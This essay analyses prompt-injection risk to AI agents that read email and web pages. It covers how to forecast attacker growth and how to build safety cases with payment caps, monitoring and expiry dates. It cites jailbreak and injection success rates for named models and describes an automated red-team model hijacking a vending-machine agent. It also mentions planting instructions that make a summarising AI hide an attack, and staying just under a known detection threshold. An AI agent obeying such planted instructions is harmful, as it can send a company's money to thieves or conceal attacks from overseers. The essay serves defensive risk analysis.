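The number of Codex users can't keep growing fivefold every five months. Among organizational customers who used either ChatGPT or Codex, 17.3% had used Codex in the previous 28 days, so that share can grow at most 5.8-fold. The share among individual users was below 1%, which leaves far more room for growth. The number of users will probably follow an S-shaped curve, but nobody can yet tell where it will flatten.

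Each user can also give agents more to do. Johnston and colleagues found that each week more than 10% of Codex users ran at least three agents at once. The share of individual users who had requested a task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours had risen nearly tenfold since the start of the year. Longer tasks often involve more reading, so growth in the number of users may understate growth in how much agents read.

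### Why encounters can outpace prevalence

Four factors multiply together:

*growth in encounters = growth in tasks × growth in items read per task × growth in prevalence × growth in exposure*

Exposure here means the malicious share of what agents read, divided by the malicious share of all content. It equals 1 if agents read pages at random, rises if attackers push their pages up the search results, and falls if search filters improve.

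With invented figures, assume that over two years the number of tasks grows 5 times, the items read per task double, prevalence grows 2.25 times and exposure grows 1.5 times. Total encounters then grow by a factor of:

*5 × 2 × 2.25 × 1.5 ≈ 34*

The encounter rate per task grows only 6.75 times, because it leaves out the growth in the number of tasks. To forecast its losses, a company should use the growth in its own agents' tasks. An insurer or regulator would need the total for all agents.

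Stein's figures suggest one reason exposure may rise. An agent with a tool for a single calendar sees only that calendar's contents, while one with a browser can open any page a stranger has written.

The factors may also rise together. If attackers follow adoption, planting will grow most in the futures where agents spread fastest. For example, suppose two futures are equally likely. In one, agents read twice as much and prevalence doesn't change, so encounters double. In the other, agents read ten times as much and prevalence grows 9.2-fold, so encounters grow 92-fold. On average, encounters grow 47-fold. Multiplying the average growth in reading (6-fold) by the average growth in prevalence (5.1-fold) would give only about 31-fold.

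For this reason, forecasting adoption and planting together within each case is better than forecasting them separately and multiplying the results. A threshold case should include the spread of agents that can make payments, since that spread causes the jump. A no-growth case might still include rapid adoption, if companies don't give agents access to money or passwords.

### Forecasts that others have published

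Google expects both the scale and the sophistication of attempted attacks to grow "in the near future". Its reasons are plausible, but it gives no amount, date or measure of sophistication. Two more malicious pages next year would therefore arguably confirm the prediction about scale, and Google could still defend the forecast after three years without any change.

The company could easily make its forecast testable by reusing its scan of Common Crawl. It could predict, for example, that the scan will find at least twice as many malicious pages per million in February 2027 as in February 2026. It could also make a forecast about sophistication by predicting how many of those pages will use a technique from published research, since its researchers reported finding few such attacks.

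Forcepoint's warning has the same problem. Its researchers believe the window for getting ahead of the threat is closing fast, according to Help Net Security, but no observation could show when the window had closed. The warning may still be good advice.

Fortune reported in March 2026 that Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, predicted bots wouldn't account for more than half of web traffic until the end of 2027. They had passed half by June 2026, about 18 months early. The forecast was about bots instead of planted instructions, but Prince had unusually good data and was still far off, which is a good reason to put a wide range around any forecast of how quickly agents will spread.

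Forecasts with probabilities can get a score even when they don't name a single outcome. The Brier score is the square of the difference between the probability and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The two-year example gives a 35% chance that the index will be above 5, since only the fast and threshold cases get that high. The score would be:

*if it happens: (0.35 − 1)² ≈ 0.42*

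*if it doesn't: (0.35 − 0)² ≈ 0.12*

Lower Brier scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25. A single result is weak evidence of skill, because a good forecaster will sometimes give a 35% chance to something that happens. Asking separate questions about email, web pages and agent skills, and checking the answers every few months, would show much sooner whether the weights were any good.

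## Choosing what a safety case may claim about attackers

A company that wants to rely on low measured rates might argue as follows:

1. Scans find very few malicious planted instructions.
2. The agent will therefore read very few of them over the next year.
3. Harm from planted instructions will therefore be rare.

Suppose the company has an invoice agent that reads 2,000 emails a month and can pay bills of up to $500 each without approval. If malicious emails were as rare as malicious web pages in Khodayari and colleagues' data, at most 0.13 per million, the agent would read at most about one every 320 years. But a single scammer could invalidate that estimate in an afternoon by sending 50 emails with hidden instructions to the company's invoice address.

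The argument fails at step 2, and more scanning can't fix it. The scans covered past web pages, not the emails the agent will read. They also averaged over millions of places that thieves had no reason to target, but an attacker who learns that this agent can pay has a reason to write to it. Step 3 is also weak because one hijack could be very expensive, but a spending limit can fix that.

### Four claims about one agent

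The company could make any of these claims instead:

| Claim about the invoice agent | Evidence it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Even if every email is hostile, losses stay below $1,000 a month | Attack success rates and tests of the spending limits | It can rule out useful agents, and success rates go out of date |
| At most five malicious emails a month will reach the agent | Counts from the company's own inbox, plus a margin | Attackers can exceed the margin cheaply |
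| The agent can't pay an account that a person hasn't approved | Tests showing that the limit holds even when the model obeys an attacker | The agent becomes less useful, and other kinds of harm remain possible |
| The agent may pay automatically while monitoring finds few attacks | Tests of how well the company detects attacks and how fast it responds | Harm can come before the response |

### Treating every email as hostile

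If the company assumes that every email carries a malicious planted instruction, it no longer has to forecast how many attackers there will be. It still needs to know how often the agent obeys such instructions and how much damage each hijack can do.

The security company Gray Swan runs a benchmark that allows comparisons between models. It uses 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, according to The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026). Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes results from the system card for Claude Opus 5, the report that Anthropic published on its tests of the model:

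| Model | Chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 20.0% |

With only one attempt, the rate was 0.2% for Opus 5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.8.

Anthropic has since released Claude Opus 5.5. Its *System Card* (2026) reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test, but is more likely than earlier models to follow certain malicious instructions. Companies may prefer a cheaper model for routine jobs like reading invoices, but Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 5.5 was less resistant to prompt injection than the larger models in its family on the Gray Swan benchmark, mostly when it operated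 a computer through its graphical interface.

OpenAI usually reports the share of attacks that its models resist. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives that share for a recent OpenAI model, so nearly 3% of attacks got through. Such a score can make a model seem much safer than it is. According to *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (Help Net Security, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol scored above 97% on several indirect injection benchmarks, yet attackers have a 20% chance of succeeding against it within 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark. The tests differ, but the number of attempts alone could explain the gap. If attempts are independent, a 1.5% failure rate per attempt gives attackers a 20% chance of succeeding at least once in 15 attempts.

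How easily an agent can be hijacked depends on how it works as well as on its model. VentureBeat reported that all 200 attempts to attack Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment failed. When the model used a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Extra safeguards reduced that to 57.1%. An invoice agent that clicks through a webmail page could therefore be much easier to hijack than one that receives emails as plain text, even if both run on the same model.

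The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against the Opus 5 browser agent in the developer's 129 test scenarios with safeguards turned on. By the 3/*n* rule, this result shows only that attacks like those in the test succeed less than about 2.3% of the time.

Attackers who adapt their text do much better than those who reuse old text. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* reports that university researchers trained small open models to resist planted instructions, after which ready-made attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time. But attackers who kept rewriting their text for around 250 tries succeeded on as many as 10% of 40 tasks. The researchers chose tasks that were known weak spots, so 10% is not a typical rate, but real attackers will look for weak spots too.

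The same researchers found that a long list of defeated attacks can be poor evidence of safety. One automated tool produced 7,132 working attacks and another produced 4,282. The model trained on the larger collection was easier to hijack. Its worst hijacking rate was 47.5%, compared with 27.5% for the model trained on the smaller collection. The researchers think this happened partly because the tools kept producing the same few tricks in different words. A company that cites thousands of blocked attacks should therefore also report how many techniques those attacks used.

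Automated attackers can also find weaknesses that people miss. GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trained to attack its other models, succeeded in 84% of scenarios against the older GPT-5.1, while human testers succeeded in only a small share. Few criminals could copy GPT-Red soon, because OpenAI keeps it internal and trained it with as much computing power as some of its largest comparable training runs. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, an outside benchmark based on office work, reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider. PromptArmor is a security vendor with an interest in finding problems, but its results are a reason not to assume that a 0% attack success rate reported by a developer holds in every workplace.

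For the invoice agent, the 0.2% rate would mean four hijacks a month if all 2,000 emails were hostile. At $500 per hijack, the company would lose $2,000. If the true rate is 1%, it would lose $10,000. If a program outside the model stopped all payments once unapproved bills reached $1,000 in a month, losses from fraudulent payments would stay below that amount at either rate. This claim depends mostly on the cap, which, unlike the success rate, doesn't get worse when attackers improve.

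### How 1% becomes 63%

PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes a 1% success rate against an adaptive attacker as a meaningful risk. If an agent has 100 independent encounters and obeys 1% of the time, the chance of at least one hijack is:

*1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%*

At 0.2% per encounter, it is still 18%. But repeated attempts in tests succeed less often than this formula predicts. The results for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*:

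| Model and test | One attempt | Number of attempts | Predicted if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, Gray Swan | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Opus 4.8, Gray Swan | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |

A likely reason is that some tasks are much harder to attack than others. Suppose an agent obeys planted instructions 10% of the time in one task out of ten and never in the other nine, for an average rate of 1%. An attacker who makes 100 attempts on a randomly chosen task will almost certainly succeed if it is the vulnerable one and can't succeed otherwise. The overall chance of success is therefore about 10%, instead of the 63% it would be if every task had a 1% rate.

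For a company, the chance is still 63% if each of the 100 encounters involves a different, randomly chosen task. If the attacker knows which task is weak and targets only that one, the chance passes 63% after ten encounters.

Copies of one attack email can all succeed or fail together. Suppose that 1% of attack emails work every time and the rest never do. An attacker who sends 100 copies of one email has a 1% chance of hijacking the agent 100 times and a 99% chance of failing completely. The expected number of hijacks is still one, but a company with a $500 limit per payment could lose $50,000 in a day. The company therefore also needs a limit on total payments.

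### Bounding the number of attacks

A company that has never received a malicious email may find it absurd to assume that every email is hostile, and could instead claim an upper limit on how many malicious ones will arrive. If it checks 12,000 emails from the past six months and finds no malicious planted instructions, the 3/*n* rule puts the past rate below about one in 4,000, or 0.5 a month. Allowing for tenfold growth, the company would claim that at most five will arrive a month. If 1% of those succeed and each hijack costs $500, the expected loss is at most $25 a month.

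This claim makes useful agents much easier to justify, but it is particularly weak for email. At the going rate for spam in the Storm study, an attacker could send 1,000 emails, 200 times the number in the claim, for about eight cents.

The company can strengthen the claim by enforcing the limit. If its mail server passes the agent no more than five emails a month from unknown senders and holds the rest for a person, attackers can't get more than five to the agent without using a known sender's account. The company then has to show that the server works and that known senders' accounts are secure, which is much easier than predicting what strangers will do.

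### The dispute over attack probabilities

Terrorism researchers have argued for years about whether anyone should assign a fixed probability to an attack. US agencies often used the formula:

*risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence*

Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, objected that this formula ignores correlations between the probability of an attack (threat), the chance that it succeeds (vulnerability) and the damage it does (consequence). He preferred models in which the defender predicts the attacker's best response to each possible defence and chooses a defence accordingly.

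Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, gave a simple example of an estimate that becomes wrong when the attacker learns it. Experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood. Knowing the ranking, the attacker avoids the top two because the defender will be ready for them and the bottom two because they would probably fail, and chooses the middle one.

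Estimates can mislead the defender even when they are kept secret. In another of their examples, the defender correctly estimates that plan A has a 30% chance of succeeding and plan B has a 60% chance. The defender expects the attacker to choose B and could spend the whole budget protecting against it. But if the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work, there is a 40% chance that it won't and the attacker will switch to A. Protecting only against B saves an expected 540,000 lives, while splitting the budget saves 576,000.

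People who attack agents can do similar research. OpenAI let GPT-Red practise in a simulation, then had it attack an AI-run vending machine in its office. The attack got the real machine to cut one item's price to $0.50, list an expensive new item at the same price and cancel another customer's order. A criminal could similarly test emails containing planted instructions on a copy of a model before sending any to a company.

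Past success rates can even point in the wrong direction, as in these invented figures from Brown and Cox:

| Attackers | Success rate of attack A | Success rate of attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 50% (500 of 1,000) | 91% (10 of 11) |
| Ordinary | 5% (5 of 100) | 10% (100 of 1,000) |
| Everyone | 46% | 11% |

Skilled and unskilled attackers alike succeed more often with attack B, but attack A looks four times as dangerous overall because skilled attackers mostly used it. If the defender makes A harder and the attackers switch to B, they will succeed more often than before. Similarly, planted emails could look harmless in a company's records because only beginners have tried them, while skilled attackers targeted coding agents.

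Ezell and colleagues, whose work Brown and Cox were criticising, had defended expected consequences as a useful first indicator of risk. Ezell replied that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples don't show that the alternative methods would work for real terrorism. Brown and Cox answered in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011) that analysts can't consider knowledge they lack, and that one counterexample disproves a general claim.

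They also cited an evaluation of a US system for predicting crises. Simple models that relied on recent conflict came close to the system's targets of 80% accuracy and 70% precision but missed every new outbreak and every end to a conflict. A forecast that planted instructions will stay as rare as they were last year could similarly have an excellent record and still miss the year they became common.

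Counterexamples show that fixed probabilities can mislead, but not how often they do. Ignoring likelihood can also lead to bad decisions. Suppose a company can afford to prevent either a planted-instruction attack that would cost it $50,000 or a fake-invoice scam on its staff that would cost it $20,000, but not both. If it considers only the damage, it will prevent the planted-instruction attack. But if that attack has a 1% chance of happening each year and the scam has a 30% chance, the expected yearly losses are $500 and $6,000, so the company has protected itself against the smaller risk.

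If safety cases could never consider how likely an attack is, many useful systems would also be impossible to justify. By the same standard, a company couldn't let a human clerk pay invoices, because the clerk would eventually be fooled if every email were an expert fraud attempt.

Brown and Cox don't go that far. They recommend considering a range of plausible probabilities and choosing the option whose worst expected loss is smallest. For the invoice agent, suppose that 1% of attacks succeed, that a quiet month brings one malicious email and a heavy month 1,000, and that staff catch every fraudulent payment they review:

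| Largest automatic payment | Monthly cost of staff reviews | Total cost, quiet month | Total cost, heavy month |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | $0 | $5 | $5,000 |
| $50 | $300 | $301 | $800 |
| None | $1,500 | $1,500 | $1,500 |

The $50 limit has the smallest worst case. On average, it also beats the $500 limit if the chance of a heavy month is above about 6.6%, so a company that prefers averages only needs to judge whether the chance is above or below that figure. Expert estimates ranging from 10% to 40% all lead to the same choice between these two limits. If the estimates range from 1% to 10%, the choice depends on which expert is right, and the company should probably choose the lower limit until it knows more.

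### Limits that hold when the model fails

The company could also design the agent so that a hijacked model can't make a fraudulent payment. The agent would only propose payments, and a separate program would reject any that didn't match an approved supplier's bank account and an existing order. A person would have to phone the supplier before changing the account details. An email like the one Barracuda found, with a hidden request to change a supplier's payment details, could then fool the model without causing a payment to the attacker.

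*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a similar argument, the inability safety case, which holds that a model isn't capable enough to cause a certain harm. The invoice agent may be capable of stealing money, but it lacks permission. Engineers can test this claim by replacing the model with a program that attempts every forbidden payment and checking that none goes through. They don't need to estimate how many attackers exist or how skilled they are.

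Developers have begun to build more flexible limits of this kind. *ARGUS* (2026) describes a system that, before an agent changes anything, checks whether a complete chain of harmless causes supports the action. For example, an order from the purchasing department could justify a payment, but a sentence in a stranger's email could not. PYMNTS describes Microsoft's FIDES system, which tracks where information comes from and uses fixed rules to stop untrusted text from controlling the agent.

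Google uses several layers of defense for the agents in Gmail and its other office products. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, lists user confirmation and rules about which tools an agent may use in sequence. Google can change these rules faster than it can retrain a model. Gavish also writes that indirect prompt injection is not a problem a company can solve once and for all, which is a good reason for a safety case not to rely only on the model's resistance.

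Limits on what the agent reads are harder to get right. In one test, PromptGuard, a tool that throws out suspicious emails and documents, blocked slightly more attacks than the university researchers' method. But with PromptGuard the agent finished the user's real task only 16% of the time, compared with 58% with the researchers' method, because PromptGuard threw out documents containing information the agent needed.

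Design limits also protect only against harms the designers considered. An agent that can't pay strangers might still email them the company's customer list. If an attacker takes over a real supplier's mailbox and sends a false invoice that matches an order, the payment program will accept it. Human approval can fail as well. If staff review 20 fraudulent payments and miss one in ten, two will go through.

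### Claims that depend on monitoring

Under the fourth claim, the agent may pay automatically only while monitoring shows that attacks are rare. For instance, if more than five malicious emails arrive in a month, the company would within a day start requiring approval for every payment. The safety case then has to show that the company will notice a change in time, but it doesn't have to predict next year's attack rate.

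Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, work through such an argument in detail. Their imaginary developer wants to show that an AI assistant won't add too much to the risk of novices causing large-scale harm. The developer pays testers to look for ways around the safeguards before release and throughout deployment. It uses their results to estimate risk:

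*yearly risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt*

Here *a* is the expected number of attempts a year and *D* is the expected damage from a successful one. *p(t)* is the chance that someone who spends time *t* on an attempt succeeds, and *f(t)* describes how much time people are willing to spend. The integral is therefore the average chance of success per attempt. The developer compares the risk with and without the assistant and promises to correct any dangerous change within a month.

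To check whether a month is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulate the sudden release of a universal jailbreak, a method that gets around the safeguards for any request. In their example, the risk takes three months to pass the threshold, so the developer has time to react.

The testers' results keep the success rate up to date, but experts supply the number of attempts. The model assumes a fixed number each year, and the simulation assumes that the jailbreak doesn't change how many people try or when. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of the model's assumptions are false but argue that a developer can make all of them conservative.

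The fixed number of attempts matters because risk is proportional to it. Suppose the risk rises steadily from 40% to 100% of the threshold over three months. If news of the jailbreak triples the number of attempts and makes the risk rise three times as fast, it reaches the threshold in one month, leaving the developer no time to spare.

A fixed number is more reasonable for their threat than for planted instructions. They count an attempt only if a novice works on it for more than two weeks, and few people will do that. Someone planting instructions can make 1,000 attempts in a few minutes. The developer in their example can also check users' identities and ban suspicious accounts, but someone who emails an invoice agent has no account to ban.

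Clymer and colleagues say that their method would probably be too slow for threats that cause harm quickly, and they leave that problem open. The invoice agent faces this problem. If 100 malicious emails arrive on one day and 1% succeed, the agent has a 63% chance of making at least one fraudulent payment in the day the company takes to respond. Monitoring can catch growth over several months, but the company also needs a daily cap on payments to limit losses on the first day of a sudden campaign.

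Research on agents from 2026 helps more with the form of these claims than with estimating the number of attackers. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) argues that traditional safety cases assume stable designs and known failures, and it proposes reusable templates for AI systems, including agents. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which covers AI systems that act in the physical world, says every claim should name the changes or observations that require new restrictions or a fresh assessment.

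*Accountable partial understanding* (2026) adds that a safety case for an agent should track how much authority people have given it. If a manager raises the invoice agent's limit from $500 to $5,000, each hijack can cost ten times as much, even though the attackers have not changed. The paper also warns that AI tools may select or summarise the evidence. An AI that summarises the agent's email logs will read the same hostile text as the agent, so an attacker could plant an instruction telling it to leave out the attack.

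*Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) proposes a strict rule that evidence from one deployment doesn't count for another, so a good result for a browser agent wouldn't support a claim about the invoice agent. This seems too strict for choosing a model, where published results are better than nothing. It seems about right for the final claim, since Opus 4.6 went from 0% in one setting to 78.6% in another.

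### When attackers respond to the safety case

A safety case can change the behaviour it describes. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies predictions that influence their own outcomes. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of a navigation app that recommends the fastest road and sends so many drivers there that the road becomes slow.

The invoice agent's payment limit could have a similar effect. Suppose the company will accept losses of $100 a month, 1% of attacks succeed, and each success costs the full limit. The company can then set:

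*limit = $100 / (0.01 × expected attacks)*

The company expects 20 attacks a month and sets the limit at $500. But if every $5 of the limit attracts one attack a month, the new limit brings 100 attacks, and the company loses $500. It recalculates from 100 attacks and cuts the limit to $100. Then 20 attacks arrive, so it raises the limit to $500 again. The company could update its forecast from accurate data every month and still be wrong each time, because changing the limit changes the number of attacks.

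The cycle stops only if the company chooses a limit of about $224. That attracts about 45 attacks, which cost $100, just as predicted. Perdomo and colleagues call such a solution performatively stable, meaning that the prediction matches the outcomes of acting on it, and they work out when repeated updating will reach one. In practice, the company doesn't know how strongly attackers respond to its limit, but it could change the limit in small steps and watch what happens.

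Feedback can also help the defender. Brown and Cox point out that credible information about defences can discourage attackers, though it has no effect on earthquakes or worn parts. If the company announces that its agent can pay only approved accounts, a thief has less reason to plant instructions for it.

Announcing a detection threshold is riskier. An attacker who knows that the company suspends automatic payments after five malicious emails in a month can send four. Someone who wants to disrupt the company can send six to force its staff to approve every invoice by hand. The company should therefore show the exact threshold to the people reviewing its safety case but leave it out of the public version.

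## Setting margins, expiry dates and warning signals

A claim that depends on attacks staying rare needs an expiry condition, meaning a date or an observed event after which the claim lapses until someone argues for it again. To set the date, a company must know how far the current attack rate is below the highest rate it can tolerate.

Suppose a purchasing agent reads a million web pages a month and can spend up to $1,000 without approval. If 1% of the malicious planted instructions it reads succeed, and each success costs the full $1,000, each malicious page costs the company an average of $10. A company that accepts an expected loss of $100 a month can tolerate ten malicious pages a month, or ten per million. If the current rate is one per million, the company has a margin of 10.

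Growth by a factor of *g* a year multiplies the rate by *g^t* after *t* years. A margin of *M* runs out when *g^t* equals *M*, which gives:

*t = ln M / ln g*

| Margin | Growth of 1.5 times a year | 3.04 times a year | 10 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7 years | 0.6 years | 0.3 years |
| 10 | 5.7 years | 2.1 years | 1 year |
| 100 | 11.4 years | 4.1 years | 2 years |

The growth rates of 1.5 and 3.04 times a year are the steady rates from the two-year forecast, and tenfold growth is a deliberately pessimistic addition. At 3.04 times a year, a margin ten times as large lasts only 2.1 years longer.

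The margin and the growth rate also have to describe the same quantity. In the earlier invented example, total encounters grew about 34-fold in two years, or by a factor of 5.8 each year, while encounters per task grew by a factor of only 2.6 each year. A margin of 10 lasts 1.3 years at the higher rate and 2.4 years at the lower one. Because the company's $100 limit applies to its total losses, it has to use the shorter period.

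### Time to notice and respond

The company needs to act before the margin runs out, so it should subtract the time it takes to notice a change and respond. Published web scans are slow. Khodayari and colleagues searched a crawl from October 2025 and published in April 2026, and Google's comparison ended in February and appeared in April. If the company relies on scans that are six months old and needs another month to change the agent's permissions, it loses seven months:

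| Growth a year | Margin of 10 lasts | After subtracting seven months | Rise in the scan that should trigger action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 5.7 years | 5.1 years | 7.9 times |
| 3.04 times | 2.1 years | 1.5 years | 5.2 times |
| 10 times | 1 year | 5 months | 2.6 times |

The last column is the margin divided by seven months of growth. With tenfold growth, when a scan shows the rate at 2.6 times its starting level, the real rate will be close to the limit by the time the company has responded.

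The formula doesn't work for threshold growth. While the rate is flat, *g* is 1 and ln *g* is zero, so the formula gives no expiry date. If the rate then rises as in the earlier threshold case, from one per million towards 77 per million, closing half the gap in a year, it passes ten per million in less than ten weeks, and a six-month-old scan would still show nothing unusual.

An earlier expiry date helps only a little. The earlier forecast put the chance of a jump within two years at 10%, or about 5% a year. A company that renews its safety case every three months still faces the same yearly chance of a jump, though an outdated claim would stay in force for less time. To limit the damage from a jump, the company needs a cap on payments and conditions that depend on events as well as dates.

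### What a count of zero can establish

The margin of 10 assumed that one page per million is currently malicious. The company can support that figure with its own logs. If they cover three million pages with no malicious instructions, the 3/*n* rule puts the past rate below one per million with 95% confidence. The agent takes three months to read that many pages. After only one month, the bound would be three per million and the margin 3.3, which growth of 3.04 times a year would use up in 1.1 years.

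Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, list the conditions that an international engineering standard sets for this kind of bound. Real use must resemble the tests, the tests must be independent, engineers must have a reliable way to recognise failures, and there must be more than 100 tests with no failures. Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station met such a requirement by testing its computer-based protection system in 5,000 simulated emergencies, to support a claim that the system would fail in fewer than 1 in 1,000 emergencies.

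Planted instructions are harder to recognise than failures at a power station, which are easy to recognise because the system should shut the reactor down every time. If the company's scanner catches only half of the planted instructions, a count of zero gives a bound of 6/*n*, and the margin falls from 10 to 5.

Bishop and Povyakalo show what happens when real use differs from the tests. In their example, a system passes 3,000 tests, which puts its failure rate below 0.1%. Only six of the tests cover one type of emergency, because the engineers expect it to make up 0.2% of real cases. If it actually makes up 10.2%, the bound rises about 40-fold, to 4%. A quick estimate, which errs on the side of caution, is:

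*new bound = old bound × largest value of (share in real use / share in tests)*

The estimated rise here is 51-fold. Running 300 more tests on the neglected type would have kept the bound to about 0.22%, even after the worst shift of that size between types.

The same calculation applies to pages. Suppose that 1% of the purchasing agent's three million clean pages came from links in strangers' emails. If that share rises to 10% next year, the bound rises from one malicious page per million to as many as ten, which uses up the whole margin. The company could prepare by checking another 270,000 pages from such links before the change.

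This method allows for changes in the mix of pages but assumes that each type of page stays as dangerous as before. *Bootstrapping confidence* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2021) similarly treats accidents in self-driving vehicles as independent events with the same probability each time. Attackers can make links in emails more dangerous without changing how many the agent opens, so no amount of past reading can guarantee that the bound will hold next year.

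Clustering weakens the bound as well. Suppose the three million pages came from 60,000 hosts, each either entirely malicious or entirely clean. The company has then made only 60,000 independent checks, and the bound is 3/60,000, or 50 per million, which is five times the rate it can tolerate. Real hosts are rarely so uniform, but a company that counts pages as independent will still calculate a bound that is too low.

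Two papers on software reliability show how to assess test results without assuming that the tests are independent. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) and *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), an assessor states a few beliefs, such as how confident they were before testing that the software would meet its target. The calculation then uses the most pessimistic assumptions that fit those beliefs. The assessor still needs a good reason for the initial beliefs.

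### An alarm at 15 encounters

A single company will struggle to detect growth in malicious instructions because they are so rare. At 0.13 per million, the purchasing agent would read one about every eight months. If the company set an alarm for two or more in a month, a doubling of the rate would trigger it in only 3% of months, and a tenfold rise in only 37%.

Planted instructions of all kinds together are more common, at about 8 per million pages in Khodayari and colleagues' crawl. If the agent normally reads 8 a month, an alarm set at 15 will sound falsely in about 2% of months, which gives about a 19% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. If the rate doubles, the alarm has a 63% chance of sounding in the first month and a 95% chance of sounding within three.

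These figures assume that encounters are independent, that the agent reads the same number and mix of pages each month, and that the scanner doesn't change. They get worse if encounters come in groups, for example because the agent reads four pages on each affected site:

| How encounters arrive | Alarm level | False alarm in a month | Doubling caught in the first month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 15 | 2% | 63% |
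| In groups of four | 15 | 14% | 57% |
| In groups of four | 24 | 2% | 21% |

Raising the alarm level to 24 removes the extra false alarms, but the company misses most doublings. Counting affected hosts instead of pages reveals the problem but doesn't solve it, because the agent still meets only two affected hosts a month. To get back to a 63% chance, the agent would have to read four times as many pages.

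The count also includes pranks, promotion and notices against AI scrapers, so it could double without any change in theft, or stay flat while theft increases. When an alarm goes off, someone should therefore look at the pages before the company concludes that attacks have doubled.

### Safety cases that change after approval

Safety engineers in other fields have proposed ways to keep a safety case up to date with this kind of evidence. In *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance*, Denney, Pai and Habli used an example from aviation to introduce the dynamic safety case, which engineers monitor and revise throughout a system's life.

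This departs from normal practice. *Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023) describes the traditional view that an argument which needs updating after a system enters service was invalid to begin with. That view makes little sense for planted instructions, because attackers can invalidate an argument that was sound when the company made it.

*A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* points out that standards require safety cases to be revised but give little advice on how to do it, and that one change can require many others. For example, if new tests show that 2% of attacks on the purchasing agent succeed instead of 1%, the tolerable rate falls from ten malicious pages a month to five. The margin falls to 5, and with growth of 3.04 times a year, it lasts 1.4 years instead of 2.1. The company also has to lower any alarm threshold that depends on the tolerable rate.

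UL 4600, a safety standard for self-driving vehicles and other autonomous products, requires companies to connect their safety cases to measurements called safety performance indicators. Each indicator has a threshold, and crossing it means that a particular claim in the safety case is false. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) stresses that a claim can also be false without any indicator showing it.

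The standard distinguishes lagging indicators, such as accidents, from leading ones that warn of serious harm before it happens, such as a backup system switching on unexpectedly. A company can't rely on lagging indicators alone under the standard. Possible responses range from driving more slowly to taking the whole fleet off the road. For the purchasing agent, a confirmed theft is a lagging indicator, and a rise in the number of malicious pages it reads is a leading one.

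After 1,000 quiet days, Laplace's rule gives a 99.9% chance that the next day will be quiet too, and one bad day lowers this only to 99.8%. Such a small drop is reasonable if bad days happen at random, but a bad day might be the start of a campaign. In *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026) propose a rule under which confidence grows slowly while an indicator stays within its threshold and drops immediately when it doesn't. This rule is better suited to attacks, but the researchers tested it only in a driving simulation, on software that detects traffic cones.

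There is little practical experience to draw on. *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots*, which applies the idea to robots that work alongside people, says that practical applications "remain scarce", and Buhl and colleagues list updating safety cases after deployment as an open research problem for advanced AI. A company that uses these methods against attackers will also be testing them under harder conditions than in the traffic cone example, because attackers try to fool the software that detects them.

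### Which signals are likely to move first

Criminals usually need tools before they can run large campaigns, and campaigns come before losses, so the warning signals will probably appear in roughly that order. The delays for forums, logs and losses are estimates.

| Signal | Who can see it | Delay | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools for sale | Companies that monitor criminal forums | Days to weeks | Sellers exaggerate, and private sales are invisible |
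| Copied templates | Search engines and researchers who scan the web | Two to six months for published scans | Harmless notices spread by copying too |
| Payment-seeking instructions | The same researchers, and payment companies whose links appear in the text | Two to six months for published scans | They show what the author wanted, not whether it worked |
| Encounters in agent logs | The company that runs the agent, and perhaps its supplier | About a day | New wording can get past the scanner |
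| Confirmed losses | Victims, banks and payment companies | Weeks or months | Victims may not notice small thefts or may keep quiet |

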